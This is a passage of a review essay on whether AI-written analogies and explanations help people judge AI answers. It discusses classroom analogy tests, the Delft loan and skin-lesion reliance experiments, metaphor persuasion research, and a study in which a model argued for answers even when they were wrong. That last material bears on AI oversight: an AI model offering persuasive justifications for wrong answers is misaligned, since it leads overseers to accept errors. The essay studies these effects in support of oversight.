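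The two teachers then taught two classes of 25 students for a week, with three lessons per class in each subject, or twelve lessons in all. They used analogies in one class and taught the other as usual. Of the 13 analogies GPT-4o supplied, the teachers used six and changed three of those. For example, GPT-4o had compared antibodies to security guards who eliminate intruders, and the biology teacher had the guards capture them instead. The same teacher rejected a high-speed lift as an analogy for proteins that speed up reactions. Lifts carry things, as some other proteins do, so students might have drawn the false candidate inference that these proteins do too.

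The physics teacher reported that the class with analogies scored nearly 20% higher on a ten-question homework assignment, mainly because the other class confused average with instantaneous velocity. A comparison with a video and a snapshot had helped the first class distinguish the two. In biology, most students who had heard the analogies could summarise what proteins do, while many in the other class copied phrases from the textbook. The classes did not differ on simpler material.

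This evidence is weak because the teachers knew which class had the analogies, may have taught it with more enthusiasm, and judged the results themselves. Shao and colleagues also ran no statistical tests on the homework. They did not measure confidence, so we don't know whether the corrected analogies also made students overconfident.

The teachers' role is the hardest part to transfer to oversight. They could correct the analogies because they already understood the subject, but the clinic's manager can't sort useful analogies from useless ones. Six teachers who later used an analogy-writing tool built by Shao and colleagues marked between 20% and 60% of its output as useless.

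### Analogies fitted to the learner

Other experiments with AI-written analogies have had better results. In *Can LLMs Teach Human Learners to Understand Concepts Through Analogies?*, Ye and Wu (2025) had language models write analogies suited to each learner's profile, then tested the learners with multiple-choice questions. They report that comprehension improved notably and engagement increased. Tailoring could explain why their results were better than those of Shao and colleagues, who gave every student the same analogies.

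But Ye and Wu's design allows simulated learners as well as real ones, and a language model that plays a student may not learn or misunderstand as a student would. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, found that even the better methods of simulating students have limited success. A simulated learner's test score also can't show how sure a person would feel after reading the same analogy.

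Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Personalized Analogies to Foster AI Literacy in Adult Novices*, taught 60 adults recruited online about two AI methods and measured their learning and confidence. Half read material from a free online course, and the other half read explanations with analogies that GPT-4 had built around their interests and prior knowledge. Scores on a multiple-choice quiz rose by almost the same amount in both groups, 2.64 points with the course material and 2.56 with the personalised analogies. But people who read the analogies reported grasping the concepts faster and were more confident that they could explain them to someone else.

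Their confidence was partly justified. Cao and colleagues had experts in AI grade participants' written explanations of the two methods:

| Expert grade after reading | Course material | Personalised analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 1.99 | 2.81 |
| Application | 0.96 | 2.04 |
| Accuracy | 2.06 | 1.87 |

People given personalised analogies explained and applied the ideas better, but not more accurately. An overseer who showed the same pattern could explain an AI's work well and still miss its errors. The course material already included analogies, so the experiment compares personalised analogies with generic ones and can't show what happens without any. The reported statistics also contain mistakes (the t-values for the two quiz gains are the gains with a minus sign), so the exact significance levels are unreliable.

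Personalised material can also make people more trusting, even though an explanation that fits its reader's interests can still be false. Participants in *Learning in Context* (2025) felt that explanations tailored to them had anticipated where they would get confused. This contributed to higher ratings for dependability, which the questionnaire defined as confidence in accuracy and reliability.

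Basing an analogy on a subject someone knows well could help them catch errors. In *Flawed but Memorable*, Bernstein and Sibia (2026) asked ten computing students to criticise analogies for programming concepts they had already studied. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had based the analogies on the students' own interests, such as karate, baking and video editing. Students who knew the subject deeply found structural flaws that nobody could have recognised without that knowledge. Bernstein and Sibia argue that a learner is an expert on the familiar half of the comparison and can check the analogy from that side. They recommend asking people what they know well, not only what they like.

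Most of the ten students found the personalised analogies more engaging or memorable than generic technical explanations. Some students trusted them more, but others examined them more closely or distrusted the tailoring itself. The researchers had asked the students to look for flaws, which may have made all of them more critical than usual. The students also knew the programming concepts, whereas many overseers would not.

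### Newer models

GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and its successors write better analogies, but no one has repeated the 30-analogy check on a current model by the same standard. *ANVIL* (2026) describes a system that makes analogies and videos for lecturers. GPT-5.2 judged 50 generated analogies and rated 88% as covering the concept adequately and 92% as having an adequately consistent mapping. These rates are much higher than GPT-4o's 16 out of 30, but the standards differ. Shao and colleagues counted an analogy as correct only if three people found no error in it, while *ANVIL* reports how many met a minimum standard as judged by a language model.

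Barakat and Kochmar (2026), in *Teaching Through Analogies*, tested how well 12 models map the parts of an analogy's source to the parts of its target. They gave each model the source, the target and shuffled lists of their parts, and counted an answer as correct only if every part was matched correctly. The best model, Grok-4-Fast, got 78% of the analogies right. Earlier researchers had found 62% for GPT-4 and 86% for people.

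The results were less encouraging when the models had to come up with their own sources. Barakat and Kochmar used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade the analogies from 1 to 3. They averaged 2.46 for coherence (whether the comparison made intuitive sense) but only 1.84 for the soundness of the mapping, which is harder for an overseer to check. Claude's mapping grades agreed only modestly with those of seven graduate students (average correlation 0.34), who did not agree much with each other either, so the grades are rough. Most of the 12 models were small or inexpensive, and none was among the strongest of 2026.

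Bernstein and Sibia used strong models. Several of the models' analogies for recursion, in which a program solves a problem by repeatedly calling itself on a smaller version, were sound. A Sudoku puzzle, for instance, has one fewer empty cell after each step, so it must end. Others fitted loosely because nothing in the familiar situation had to keep shrinking. The researchers did not choose the analogies for structural accuracy and give no error rate, so these examples show only that strong models still produce loose analogies.

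### Would fewer errors cure overconfidence?

Better analogies would do less harm. If 14 of 30 analogies are wrong, a reader who believes all of them is misled about 47% of the time. If a better model gets 10% wrong, the same reader is misled 10% of the time without being any more careful. Better analogies might also improve understanding enough to justify the confidence that analogies create.

However, the school test gives little reason to expect overconfidence to disappear. Confidence also rose with correct analogies, and the largest drop on any question came with an analogy the researchers had classed as correct. Its fault was an omission, and every analogy omits something, because one that reproduced every detail of the target would be as hard to understand as the target. An obvious mistake, such as the watermelon-cutting seed, gives readers a reason to go back to the textbook. As models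 stop making such mistakes, readers will have fewer reasons to check, and the remaining errors will probably be ones that only an expert can see.

An analogy can also be accurate when the work it explains is wrong. For example, milk in a fridge is a good analogy for a stored copy even if the AI left out the step that refreshes the copy.

Having readers complete part of an explanation may help more than improving the explanation. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, Klopukh (2026) had people read passages on natural and social science, then either reread them, review a study guide written by ChatGPT, or fill in blanks in a version of that guide. People enjoyed both guides more than rereading, but neither improved overall test scores. Only the version with blanks reduced overconfidence, and it also improved relative accuracy, meaning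 how well people could tell which passages they understood better. The guides were not analogies, but an AI could also leave blanks in an analogy. For example, it could compare the stored copy to milk in a fridge, then ask the manager to complete a sentence about what happens to the copy when a patient books a slot.

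## Analogies for reviewers of loan and skin-lesion advice

Unlike the experiments with analogies described so far, those run by a team led by Gaole He at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands had people decide whether to follow an AI's answer. In a study published in 2023, members of the public approved or rejected loan applications with advice from an AI system. In another, published in 2024, they judged from photographs whether skin lesions were cancerous. Some participants also received analogies.

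Both AI systems are old by 2026 standards. Each only chose between two answers to one kind of question, and the explanations followed fixed templates. An overseer today may have to review a long piece of work with an explanation that the AI wrote itself. But both systems were more accurate than the people they advised, which is the basic difficulty in scalable oversight.

### Counting only the disagreements

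In both studies, participants answered each question twice, first alone and then after seeing the AI's advice. The simplest measures are how often the final answer matches the AI's and how often people who initially disagreed with the AI switch to its answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, points out that these rates don't show whether people were right to follow the advice.

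Researchers can instead count how much of the right advice people followed and how much of the wrong advice they ignored. *Explain To Decide* (2023) objects that this can't distinguish good judgement from coincidence, since a person may simply have had the same answer as the AI all along. Max Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two measures that leave out every case in which the person and the AI agreed at the start. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets them out case by case:

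- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose a loan officer disagrees with an AI on 12 applications. The AI is right on 8 of them, and she switches to its answer on 6, so her relative AI reliance is 75%. The AI is wrong on the other 4, and she keeps her own answer on 1, so her relative self-reliance is 25%. She switched 75% of the time whether the AI was right or wrong, so her switching did not distinguish good advice from bad. When a question has only two possible answers, the two measures add up to 100% for anyone who switches equally often in both cases, and to more than 100% for anyone who switches more often when the AI is right.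 *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applies the measures to advice from language models and compares the two switching rates as a ratio.

Neither of Schemmer's measures covers errors that the person and the AI share. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, leave these cases out because an answer that already matches the advice doesn't clearly show reliance on it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) lists every combination of first answer, advice and final answer, including one in which the person and the AI both start out wrong and the person ends up right. An overseer would want that result, but neither measure counts it. Both measures also require an answer from the person before she sees the advice. The clinic's manager has no view on stored copies until she reads the AI's proposal, so nobody could calculate either measure for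 her.

*Explain To Decide* reports that in Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, explanations affected how often people accepted right advice but had no significant effect on how often they resisted wrong advice.

### As reliable as a weather forecast

People often follow an AI's advice less than its accuracy justifies. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) suspected that people don't really understand what a figure such as "75% accurate" means, and that an analogy might help.

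The researchers recruited 281 people online to judge ten loan applications, each listing details such as income, credit history and loan size. Participants earned a 10 pence bonus for each correct decision. The researchers had deliberately included difficult applications, and in a pilot, 20 people working without advice got 43% right, worse than chance. The AI's advice was correct for seven of the ten applications.

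One group saw only the AI's advice. A second also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third read the same figure with one of three analogies, which likened the system's reliability to the accuracy of five-day weather forecasts, the effectiveness of the AstraZeneca covid vaccine, or the punctuality of French trains. The real success rate was near 75% for all three.

The groups did not differ significantly on any measure of reliance. They did differ in how many loans they judged correctly (p = .003), but in the wrong direction for the analogies:

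| Group | Loans judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Advice only | 54% |
| Advice and "75% accurate" | 55% |
| Advice, "75% accurate" and an analogy | 48% |

Analogies had only a limited effect on trust. The three groups gave similar answers on all four trust scales. Within the analogy group, people who knew the analogy's source well felt they understood the system better (3.3 to 3.4 out of 5 on average) than those who hardly knew it (2.9 to 3.0). They also found the analogy much more useful (4.0 out of 5 for the most familiar, 2.1 for the least). But they relied on the system no more appropriately than the others.

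An overall accuracy figure could hardly have helped participants tell correct advice from incorrect advice, because it applies equally to all ten loans. Even someone who understands it perfectly can't use it to identify the three wrong pieces of advice. At most, it can help a person decide how readily to accept advice in general. For these participants, who averaged 52%, the best simple policy was to accept all of it.

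Another difficulty was that the researchers had chosen the sources for their measured reliability, but participants relied on how reliable they believed the sources to be. One commented, "I find the weather forecast to be wrong most of the time", and trusted the AI accordingly. Another believed French trains were highly efficient and so did not trust the comparison. Gentner and Gentner's students had the same trouble with reservoirs, which they thought they understood. Of the 57 people who commented negatively, 14 were unfamiliar with the source, 8 distrusted it, and another 14 said the percentage was clear enough by itself.

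In a follow-up with 248 new participants, everyone saw all three analogies, each with four loans. Familiarity ranged from 1.7 out of 6 for French trains to 5.1 for the weather forecast, yet reliance did not differ significantly between the three. This suggests that the choice of source wasn't the main problem. The evidence is weaker than it would seem from the number of participants, because the AI was wrong on only one of each analogy's four loans, so each person had at most one chance per analogy to resist bad advice. The follow-up also had no group without analogies, so it couldn't test whether analogies lower accuracy.

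### Overestimating one's own skill

He and colleagues conclude that people understood the accuracy figure well enough but overestimated themselves. Someone who expects to get 80% of loans right has no reason to defer to a system that gets 75%. On this account, the analogies did harm by reminding people that the system could fail. One participant wrote that even weather experts "cannot be 100% sure at all times", and that this helped them decide how far to follow the advice. People may then have felt it was less risky to rely on themselves, although relying on the AI was the safer choice.

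Other experiments support the first part. In work by Ming Yin and colleagues that the loan study cites, people relied more on an AI after they saw how well they and the system had each done halfway through the task. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju tested overestimation directly with logical reasoning problems. People who overestimated their performance tended to follow the AI too little, according to the summary in He's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). A tutorial with performance feedback reduced the problem but led some people who had underestimated themselves to overestimate themselves.

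The loan study did not measure how well participants thought they were doing, so the explanation is still a guess in that case. Besides being reluctant to follow the AI, participants also followed it when it was wrong. Of their errors, 51% came from following wrong advice and 49% from rejecting right advice.

Wariness alone also can't easily explain the size of the fall in accuracy. If the analogies made people equally less likely to accept right and wrong advice, then with seven right answers and three wrong ones, each 10-point drop in acceptance would lose 0.7 correct decisions and gain 0.3, a net loss of 0.4 out of ten. The analogy group made 0.6 fewer correct decisions than the group with advice only, which would require a 15-point drop. With about 100 people in each group, a drop that large would almost certainly have been statistically significant, but He and colleagues found no significant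 drop. Either the analogy group happened to be worse at judging loans, or the analogies made people slightly worse at telling good advice from bad. The second possibility is more worrying than the one the researchers discuss, but one unexpected result isn't enough to establish it.

### A winning ball in a jar

Doctors have used analogies to explain numbers for much longer, because patients find small probabilities hard to interpret. Barilli, Savadori and colleagues (2010), in *From chance to choice*, tested a common one, in which people imagine drawing a winning ball from a jar. Participants rated how likely an event seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. He and colleagues give these averages from the experiment:

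| Chance | Without the analogy | With the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 900 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

The first chance is nine times the second, but people who did not see the analogy rated the two only 0.4 points apart. The analogy lowered both ratings by one point and left the gap unchanged. Patients who heard it would worry less about both serious and slight risks. The pattern is the same when an analogy makes an overseer accept more answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

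Barilli and colleagues found that the analogy made both catching malaria on a trip to Africa and winning a million-euro lottery seem less likely, so it did more than reassure people about illness. In a second experiment, about hepatitis A, a "forced" version of the analogy lowered the perceived risk, but a "weak" version did not. Small changes in how a doctor presents the jar can therefore change how worried a patient feels about the same number.

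Some of the same researchers had more success with comparisons that give people a scale. Pighin, Savadori and Barilli (2013), in *Using Comparison Scenarios to Improve Prenatal Risk Communication*, had people judge the risk that a foetus has a chromosomal anomaly. Ratings differed significantly between higher and lower risks when the number came with two other numerical risks for comparison, but not when it stood alone. Only people who were good with numbers benefited, though, and patients who struggle with numbers presumably need the help more.

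A picture can also correct a bias that an analogy does not. People find a risk of "1 in 200" more alarming than one of "5 in 1000", although the two are equal. *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* describes seven experiments on this bias. A verbal analogy did not reduce it, but it disappeared when people saw an icon array, a grid of small symbols that shows how many people out of the total are affected.

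He and colleagues based their optimism on two other studies. In one, comparisons with a number of cigarettes smoked per day helped people with weak numerical skills tell levels of risk apart. In the other, familiar analogies ("as a car alarm is to theft") helped people with strong numerical skills solve difficult medical problems and people with weak skills solve easy ones. So analogies for numbers can do more than shift everyone's ratings up or down.

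The successful comparisons between risks include more than one point on the scale, which the loan study's analogies did not. An AI that compared one answer to tomorrow's weather forecast and another to next week's would at least give an overseer a reason to treat the two answers differently. This would help only if the AI's confidence in each answer were accurate, and neither Delft experiment tested it.

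### Six hundred analogies from the public

The skin-lesion study needed analogies for medical features rather than percentages. Its AI system's explanations used features that doctors look for in a lesion, such as streaks or a blue-white veil, and most people don't know what these imply. In *It Is Like Finding a Polar Bear in the Savannah!*, He, Balayn and colleagues (2022) proposed translating this kind of explanation into common knowledge. Their example compares an AI identifying prostate cancer from certain glands in a tissue sample to someone recognising a unicorn by its horn.

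They argue that lay people need only enough understanding to make a good decision, just as airline passengers don't need to know the four forces of flight before they board. This is reasonable for a patient or a loan applicant. But passengers can safely board without this knowledge because somebody else has inspected the plane, and an overseer has the inspector's role.

To get the analogies, the researchers paid 100 people online to write six each, 600 in all. The writers saw a photograph of food, which an AI had classed as high or low in calories, or of a room, which it had classed as a bedroom, hospital room and so on. They then chose one of six sentence templates and filled in the blanks. The templates covered different strengths of evidence:

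| Strength of evidence | What the template states |
|---|---|
| Positive | The feature is a definite sign of the answer |
| Positive | The feature typically goes with the answer |
| Inconclusive | The feature is not enough to settle the answer |
| Inconclusive | The feature has nothing to do with the answer |
| Negative | The feature seldom goes with the answer |
| Negative | The feature contradicts the answer |

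Five experts with some knowledge of machine learning rated 294 of the analogies. About a third were not factually true as written, often because the writer had reversed the two parts. One writer, for example, called a pink feather a definite sign of a flamingo but must have meant the reverse. The experts rated the true analogies high on familiarity (4.2 out of 5) and simplicity (4.1), but lower on how similar the relations were (3.0) and how well the parts matched (2.7), the two qualities that matter most in structure-mapping theory.

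The researchers then checked which qualities went with a high rating for helpfulness:

| Quality of the analogy | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Simple enough for others to understand | 0.47 |
| Usable in other contexts | 0.45 |
| Similar relations in source and target | 0.37 |
| Familiar source | 0.31 |
| Parts of source and target match | 0.19 |

All five correlations are significant, and He and colleagues take them as support for their list of qualities. Their relative strengths are less reassuring for an overseer. Helpfulness correlates most strongly with simplicity and usability in other contexts, but an analogy that would fit many other contexts can't contain much about the case at hand. Helpfulness correlates most weakly with a close match of parts, which an overseer would need to draw sound candidate inferences.

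The ratings are too rough to put much weight on the order. The experts' agreement scored 0.14 for helpfulness and 0.03 for familiarity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One analogy compared lemon seldom appearing in high-calorie food to hair being irrelevant to recognising a human. Two experts rated its helpfulness 5, two rated it 1, and one rated it 2. Each expert also rated every quality of an analogy at once, so an expert in a generous mood would raise all the ratings and create correlations between them.

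### Skin lesions and five kinds of explanation

He, Balayn and colleagues (2024, *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability*) tested whether such analogies improve decisions. They removed the untrue and complicated ones, then selected by hand, which left 37. They showed 280 people photographs of 14 skin lesions and asked whether each was benign or malignant. Most participants reported no knowledge or experience of skin cancer. The AI's advice was correct for 10 of the 14 lesions.

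The AI's explanations came from a simple calculation. For each feature, the system multiplied how strongly the feature appeared in the photograph by a weight it had learned, which gave the feature's contribution:

s = w × c

A positive s pointed towards malignant and a negative s towards benign. The explanation described a feature as strong evidence if the absolute value of s was at least 0.5, described it as moderate evidence if the value was between 0.1 and 0.5, and left it out if the value was below 0.1. The researchers also renamed features such as "irregular streaks" to "type 1" or "type 2" so that the names wouldn't give away the answer.

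For a lesion without type 1 streaks, the five groups saw the following:

| Group | What came with the AI's answer |
|---|---|
| Advice only | Nothing |
| Feature | Absence of type 1 streaks is strong evidence |
| Importance | Type 1 streaks are a definite sign of a malignant lesion, so their absence supports "benign" |
| Analogy | The same statement, then: "This is like how a beak is a definite sign of a bird" |
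| Analogy on request | The same statement as the importance group, with a button that brought up an analogy |

The importance group did best when the AI was right:

| Group | First wrong, AI right: switched | First right, AI wrong: kept answer | All 14 images judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 53% | 32% | 63% |
| Feature | 49% | 48% | 64% |
| Importance | 70% | 35% | 65% |
| Analogy | 54% | 39% | 62% |
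| Analogy on request | 58% | 43% | 63% |

People who read the plain statement of importance accepted right advice significantly more often than people who read the same statement with an analogy, saw only the advice, or saw only the features. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they resisted wrong advice (p = .187) or in overall accuracy (p = .703). According to He and colleagues, the plain statement reduced people's tendency to ignore good advice but may also have led them to follow bad advice.

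They also report that the importance group was right on 65% of the images where it had first disagreed with the AI, against about 50% for the group with analogies, which they treat as a sign of more appropriate reliance. But the results for each image imply that the average participant disagreed with the AI on about 6 images and that the AI was right on 4.4 of them. Someone who always switched to the AI's answer would therefore have been right on 73%, more than any group. The importance group's higher figure may mostly reflect a greater readiness to switch.

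The results for each image also show how little discrimination there was in the study as a whole. Over all five groups, people's final answers agreed with the AI on 80% of the images where it was right and on 78% of those where it was wrong. They had started at 56% and 60%, so the advice pulled them towards the AI's answer in both cases. Confidence, rated from −2 to 2, followed the same course:

| Average confidence | Before the advice | After the advice |
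|---|---|---|
| Images where the AI was right | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Images where the AI was wrong | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Seeing the advice raised people's confidence in their answers by about the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong. A hospital that used their confidence to decide which images needed a second opinion would have gained almost nothing. Only 4% of people judged one benign lesion correctly at first, yet people were more confident about it than about any other image. The AI's correct advice raised that share to 37% and lowered people's confidence, which did not fall on any other image.

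The figures for resisting wrong advice need particular caution because the AI was wrong on only four images. People made the same mistake on their own 60% of the time, which left an average of 1.6 images per person on which they could resist wrong advice. Some people had none. The group averages suggest that people kept about 40% of their right answers when the AI's advice was wrong. Pooling the answers to each image gives about 54%, if almost nobody changed an answer that the AI agreed with. The second figure would mean that people could distinguish right advice from wrong advice a little. A study meant to measure resistance to bad advice would need an AI that makes more errors, or more images.

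### Why the analogies did not help

Analogies did not help people learn what the features meant either. When participants were later asked which features went with benign lesions and which with malignant ones, the groups that had seen explanations scored about the same. Participants took no longer to read the analogies than the plain statements, and reported no more effort. Overload therefore seems unlikely to explain the result, although each photograph came with four to seven explanations and a few people complained of too much information.

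He et al. think the analogies seemed implausible. Only 25% of the people who always saw analogies found them helpful, compared with 52% of those who could ask for them. Some participants couldn't connect the everyday comparison with the medical feature, and others found it irrelevant. One complained that the analogies explained nothing: "It was essentially saying water is wet". If people treat an implausible explanation as a sign of a wrong answer, a silly analogy might make them reject good advice.

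In line with the first half of this account, people who found the analogies more helpful trusted the system more (correlations of about 0.3). But how helpful they found the analogies did not correlate significantly with how they relied on the advice, so the second half has no direct support. The group that could request analogies saw the same statement as the importance group, yet accepted correct advice in 58% of cases, compared with 70% in the importance group. Either the button and the analogies it showed did some harm, or the importance group's result was partly due to chance.

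A deeper problem is that the analogies conveyed only how strong a piece of evidence was. The beak analogy doesn't explain why streaks form in a cancerous lesion, how the AI detected them, or what might fool it. Streaks stand for the beak and malignancy for the bird, and the only relation between them is "is a definite sign of", which the sentence before the analogy had already stated in plain words. The researchers also drew each analogy at random from those with the right strength of evidence, so it had no other connection with the lesion. An analogy about a mechanism, such as one comparing a stored copy to milk in a fridge, lets readers draw far more inferences, both true and false.

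Even an analogy this small can suggest a false candidate inference. The AI in the example used the absence of streaks as evidence. All birds have beaks, so anything without a beak is not a bird, and a reader might conclude by analogy that a lesion without streaks is not malignant. But the system counted four other features as signs of malignancy, and a malignant lesion might have one of those instead. The bird comparison hides the fact that streaks can be strong evidence of cancer when present, while their absence proves very little. A beak is also enough by itself to identify a bird, whereas other features can outweigh a contribution of 0.5 in the AI's calculation.

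The results are therefore a poor guide to how the clinic's manager would respond to the milk analogy. Her situation would be closer to the participants' if the AI had told her that a slow page is a sign of repeated fetching, as smoke is a sign of fire. That analogy would convey how sure the AI is of its diagnosis, but she couldn't use it to find the missing step that refreshes the copy. He and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that analogies can express more complex relations than the ones they tested.

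They also warn that an analogy can't be more faithful than the explanation it translates. If the AI's list of features misrepresents how it reached its answer, the analogy will repeat the mistake, and its familiar form may make the mistake more persuasive.

### The case for better and more personal analogies

Despite these results, He and colleagues think that high-quality analogies could still help. Even the experts disagreed about the same analogies, which suggests that common knowledge varies between people and that an analogy should suit its reader. Participants asked for closer links between source and target and for sources nearer to medicine. Some found analogies for obvious points condescending. The researchers therefore recommend personalising analogies and offering them when the reader wants them.

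People who could request analogies did slightly better than those who always saw them, both at accepting right advice and at resisting wrong advice. This is mildly encouraging, but neither difference was significant. Offering analogies on request spares people who don't want them, but it could miss those who need help most, because people who wrongly believe they understand have no reason to ask for one.

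Neither study tested a personalised analogy. In both, people who liked or knew an analogy felt better about the system but did not rely on it more appropriately, so personalisation might mainly make people feel better about the system. Bernstein and Sibia's students provide better support for personalisation, because they used their knowledge of their own hobbies to find structural flaws in analogies drawn from them. However, even a keen birdwatcher would find little to criticise in an analogy to a beak.

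In his dissertation, He became more cautious, warning that explanations by analogy may create an illusion of explanatory depth and so lead people to rely too much on an AI. He argues that designers should match the plausibility of an explanation to the trustworthiness of the system, rather than just making explanations as convincing as possible. The warning is sensible, but the skin-lesion study provides little evidence for it, because people given analogies accepted less advice than those given the plain statement. The recommendation is also hard to carry out for individual answers. To make its explanation less convincing when its answer is wrong, a system would have to detect that the answer was probably wrong, and it would then do better to report that directly.

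An older proposal draws analogies from the AI's own data. In *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier (2020) suggests explaining a decision through two pairs of cases that differ in the same way. In his example, an AI has put a scientific journal in category B instead of A. The explanation for the journal's manager compares it with a journal in category A, and shows that the two differ in the same way as another pair of journals, one in A and one in B. If the difference in both pairs is 100 articles a year, the manager learns that this difference led the AI to choose B.

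A formula measures how well the two pairs match. For a feature on a scale from 0 to 1, with values a and b in the first pair and c and d in the second, the match is

1 − |(a − b) − (c − d)|

as long as both differences go in the same direction, and 0 otherwise. The average over all features gives the overall match. In an invented loan example, two past applicants have credit scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the AI approved the first and rejected the second. A third applicant, whom the AI approved, has 0.8, and the new applicant has 0.35. The differences are 0.5 and 0.45, so the match on this feature is 0.95.

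Hüllermeier illustrates the idea with examples but does not test it on people making decisions. A comparison with earlier applicants would not help a reader who knows nothing about loans, and it shows only that the AI was consistent, not that it was right. But unlike an analogy to a weather forecast or a beak, the comparison changes with each application. A loan officer could look up the three earlier applicants, check whether those who got loans had repaid them, and notice if the new applicant differed in a way the AI had ignored.

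## Explanations that persuade whether or not the answer is right

The analogies in the Delft experiments had so little content that they could hardly persuade anyone. Richer comparisons might, but that helps an overseer only if they persuade more often when the AI is right. Psychologists studying how comparisons persuade have mostly looked at metaphor. More recently, several teams have tested whether explanations from language models make people accept wrong answers along with right ones.

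### Crime as a beast or a virus

A metaphor can work like an analogy that leaves the reader to supply the mapping. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, had 485 students read a short report about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting it, with the same crime figures in both versions. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Of those who read about a beast, 74% emphasised enforcement, such as more police and harsher sentences. Of those who read about a virus, 56% did, and the rest emphasised reforms such as better schools and more jobs.

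Structure-mapping theory predicts this result. Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked 28 other people how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. The respondents wanted to hunt down the beast and kill or cage it, and to find the source of the virus and stop it spreading. The students seem to have carried these remedies over to crime.

When participants were asked to underline the part of the report that most influenced their answers, only 3% chose the metaphor, and most chose the crime figures. If metaphors influence people without their noticing, there is little point in asking overseers whether an analogy swayed them.

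Later experiments in the series replaced the vivid phrases with a single word, "beast" or "virus". The effect remained when the word was in the report's first sentence but disappeared when it was in the last. It also disappeared when people only gave a synonym for the word before reading a report without the metaphor, so the word has to describe crime to have an effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that a metaphor works by shaping how people understand what they read next. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), they found that metaphors also influenced people who chose from a list of solutions.

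Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, could not reproduce this last finding in four experiments. They added a neutral version ("Crime is a problem"). Their largest experiment had 1,026 people, enough to detect a small effect.

| How people met the metaphor | Favoured enforcement: beast | Favoured enforcement: virus |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout the report (2011) | 74% | 56% |
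| One word at the start (2011) | 71% | 54% |
| Only as a word to find a synonym for (2011) | 64% | 65% |
| One word at the start, then a choice of what to investigate (2011) | 40% | 22% |
| One word at the end, then a choice of what to investigate (2011) | 31% | 36% |
| One word at the start, then a ranking of five measures (Steen and colleagues, largest experiment) | 53% | 55% |

With the neutral version, 56% ranked an enforcement measure first. In two of the experiments, Steen and colleagues also measured people's preferences before they read the report. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read.

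Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first experiments. In two new experiments, they again found that the metaphors affected people's reasoning. The effect therefore seems to depend on the wording, the options offered and what people already believe, and is probably smaller than the original 18 points.

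Reviews that combine many experiments also suggest a small effect. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor a Meta-Analysis* compares metaphorical messages with literal ones and reports an average correlation of .07 between metaphor use and attitude change. If half of all readers were persuaded, this would mean persuading about 53.5% of those who read the metaphor and 46.5% of those who read the literal message. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, by Brugman, Burgers and Vis, combines 91 results from 34,783 people. The effects were again small on average and varied widely.

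These experiments can't show whether metaphors make people worse at judging, because crime policy questions have no established correct answers. They do suggest that putting the analogy after the technical account is an easy precaution. The evidence for this is one pair of experiments in a disputed series, although a direct comparison of the two experiments gives p ≈ .02.

### A case for the answer, or a case on both sides

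To find out whether explanations persuade people of wrong answers, researchers need questions with known answers that participants can't work out themselves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The 125 participants, recruited online, were high-school graduates who knew the basics of these subjects but could seldom solve such hard problems. They were in a position close to the clinic manager's, though they understood more of what they read.

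Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants earned 3 dollars, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement. They were in five groups of 25:

- One group saw only the problem and the answer.
- One also saw the reasoning trace, the full text that R1 had produced on its way to the answer.
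- One saw a short summary of the trace, similar to what most AI companies show their users.
- One saw a case for the answer. A different model, DeepSeek V3, received the problem and R1's answer with instructions to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong.
- One saw a case for and against, in which V3 gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not.

The last column of the table applies the d′ formula to the groups' acceptance rates.

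| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 60% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 56% | 0.39 |
| Case for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% | 0.44 |
| Case for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% | 0.54 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw traces accepted 15 points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, as a helpful explanation should lead them to do. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by 4. The paper concludes that both made people accept more answers whether or not they were right, and that only explanations giving the case for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The results support this conclusion to some extent for one-sided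 explanations, but not for traces.

People who saw traces and people who saw the case for and against an answer had about the same d′, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones. The two groups also made the same share of correct judgements. People who saw both sides were more cautious, accepting about 7 percentage points fewer of both the right and the wrong answers.

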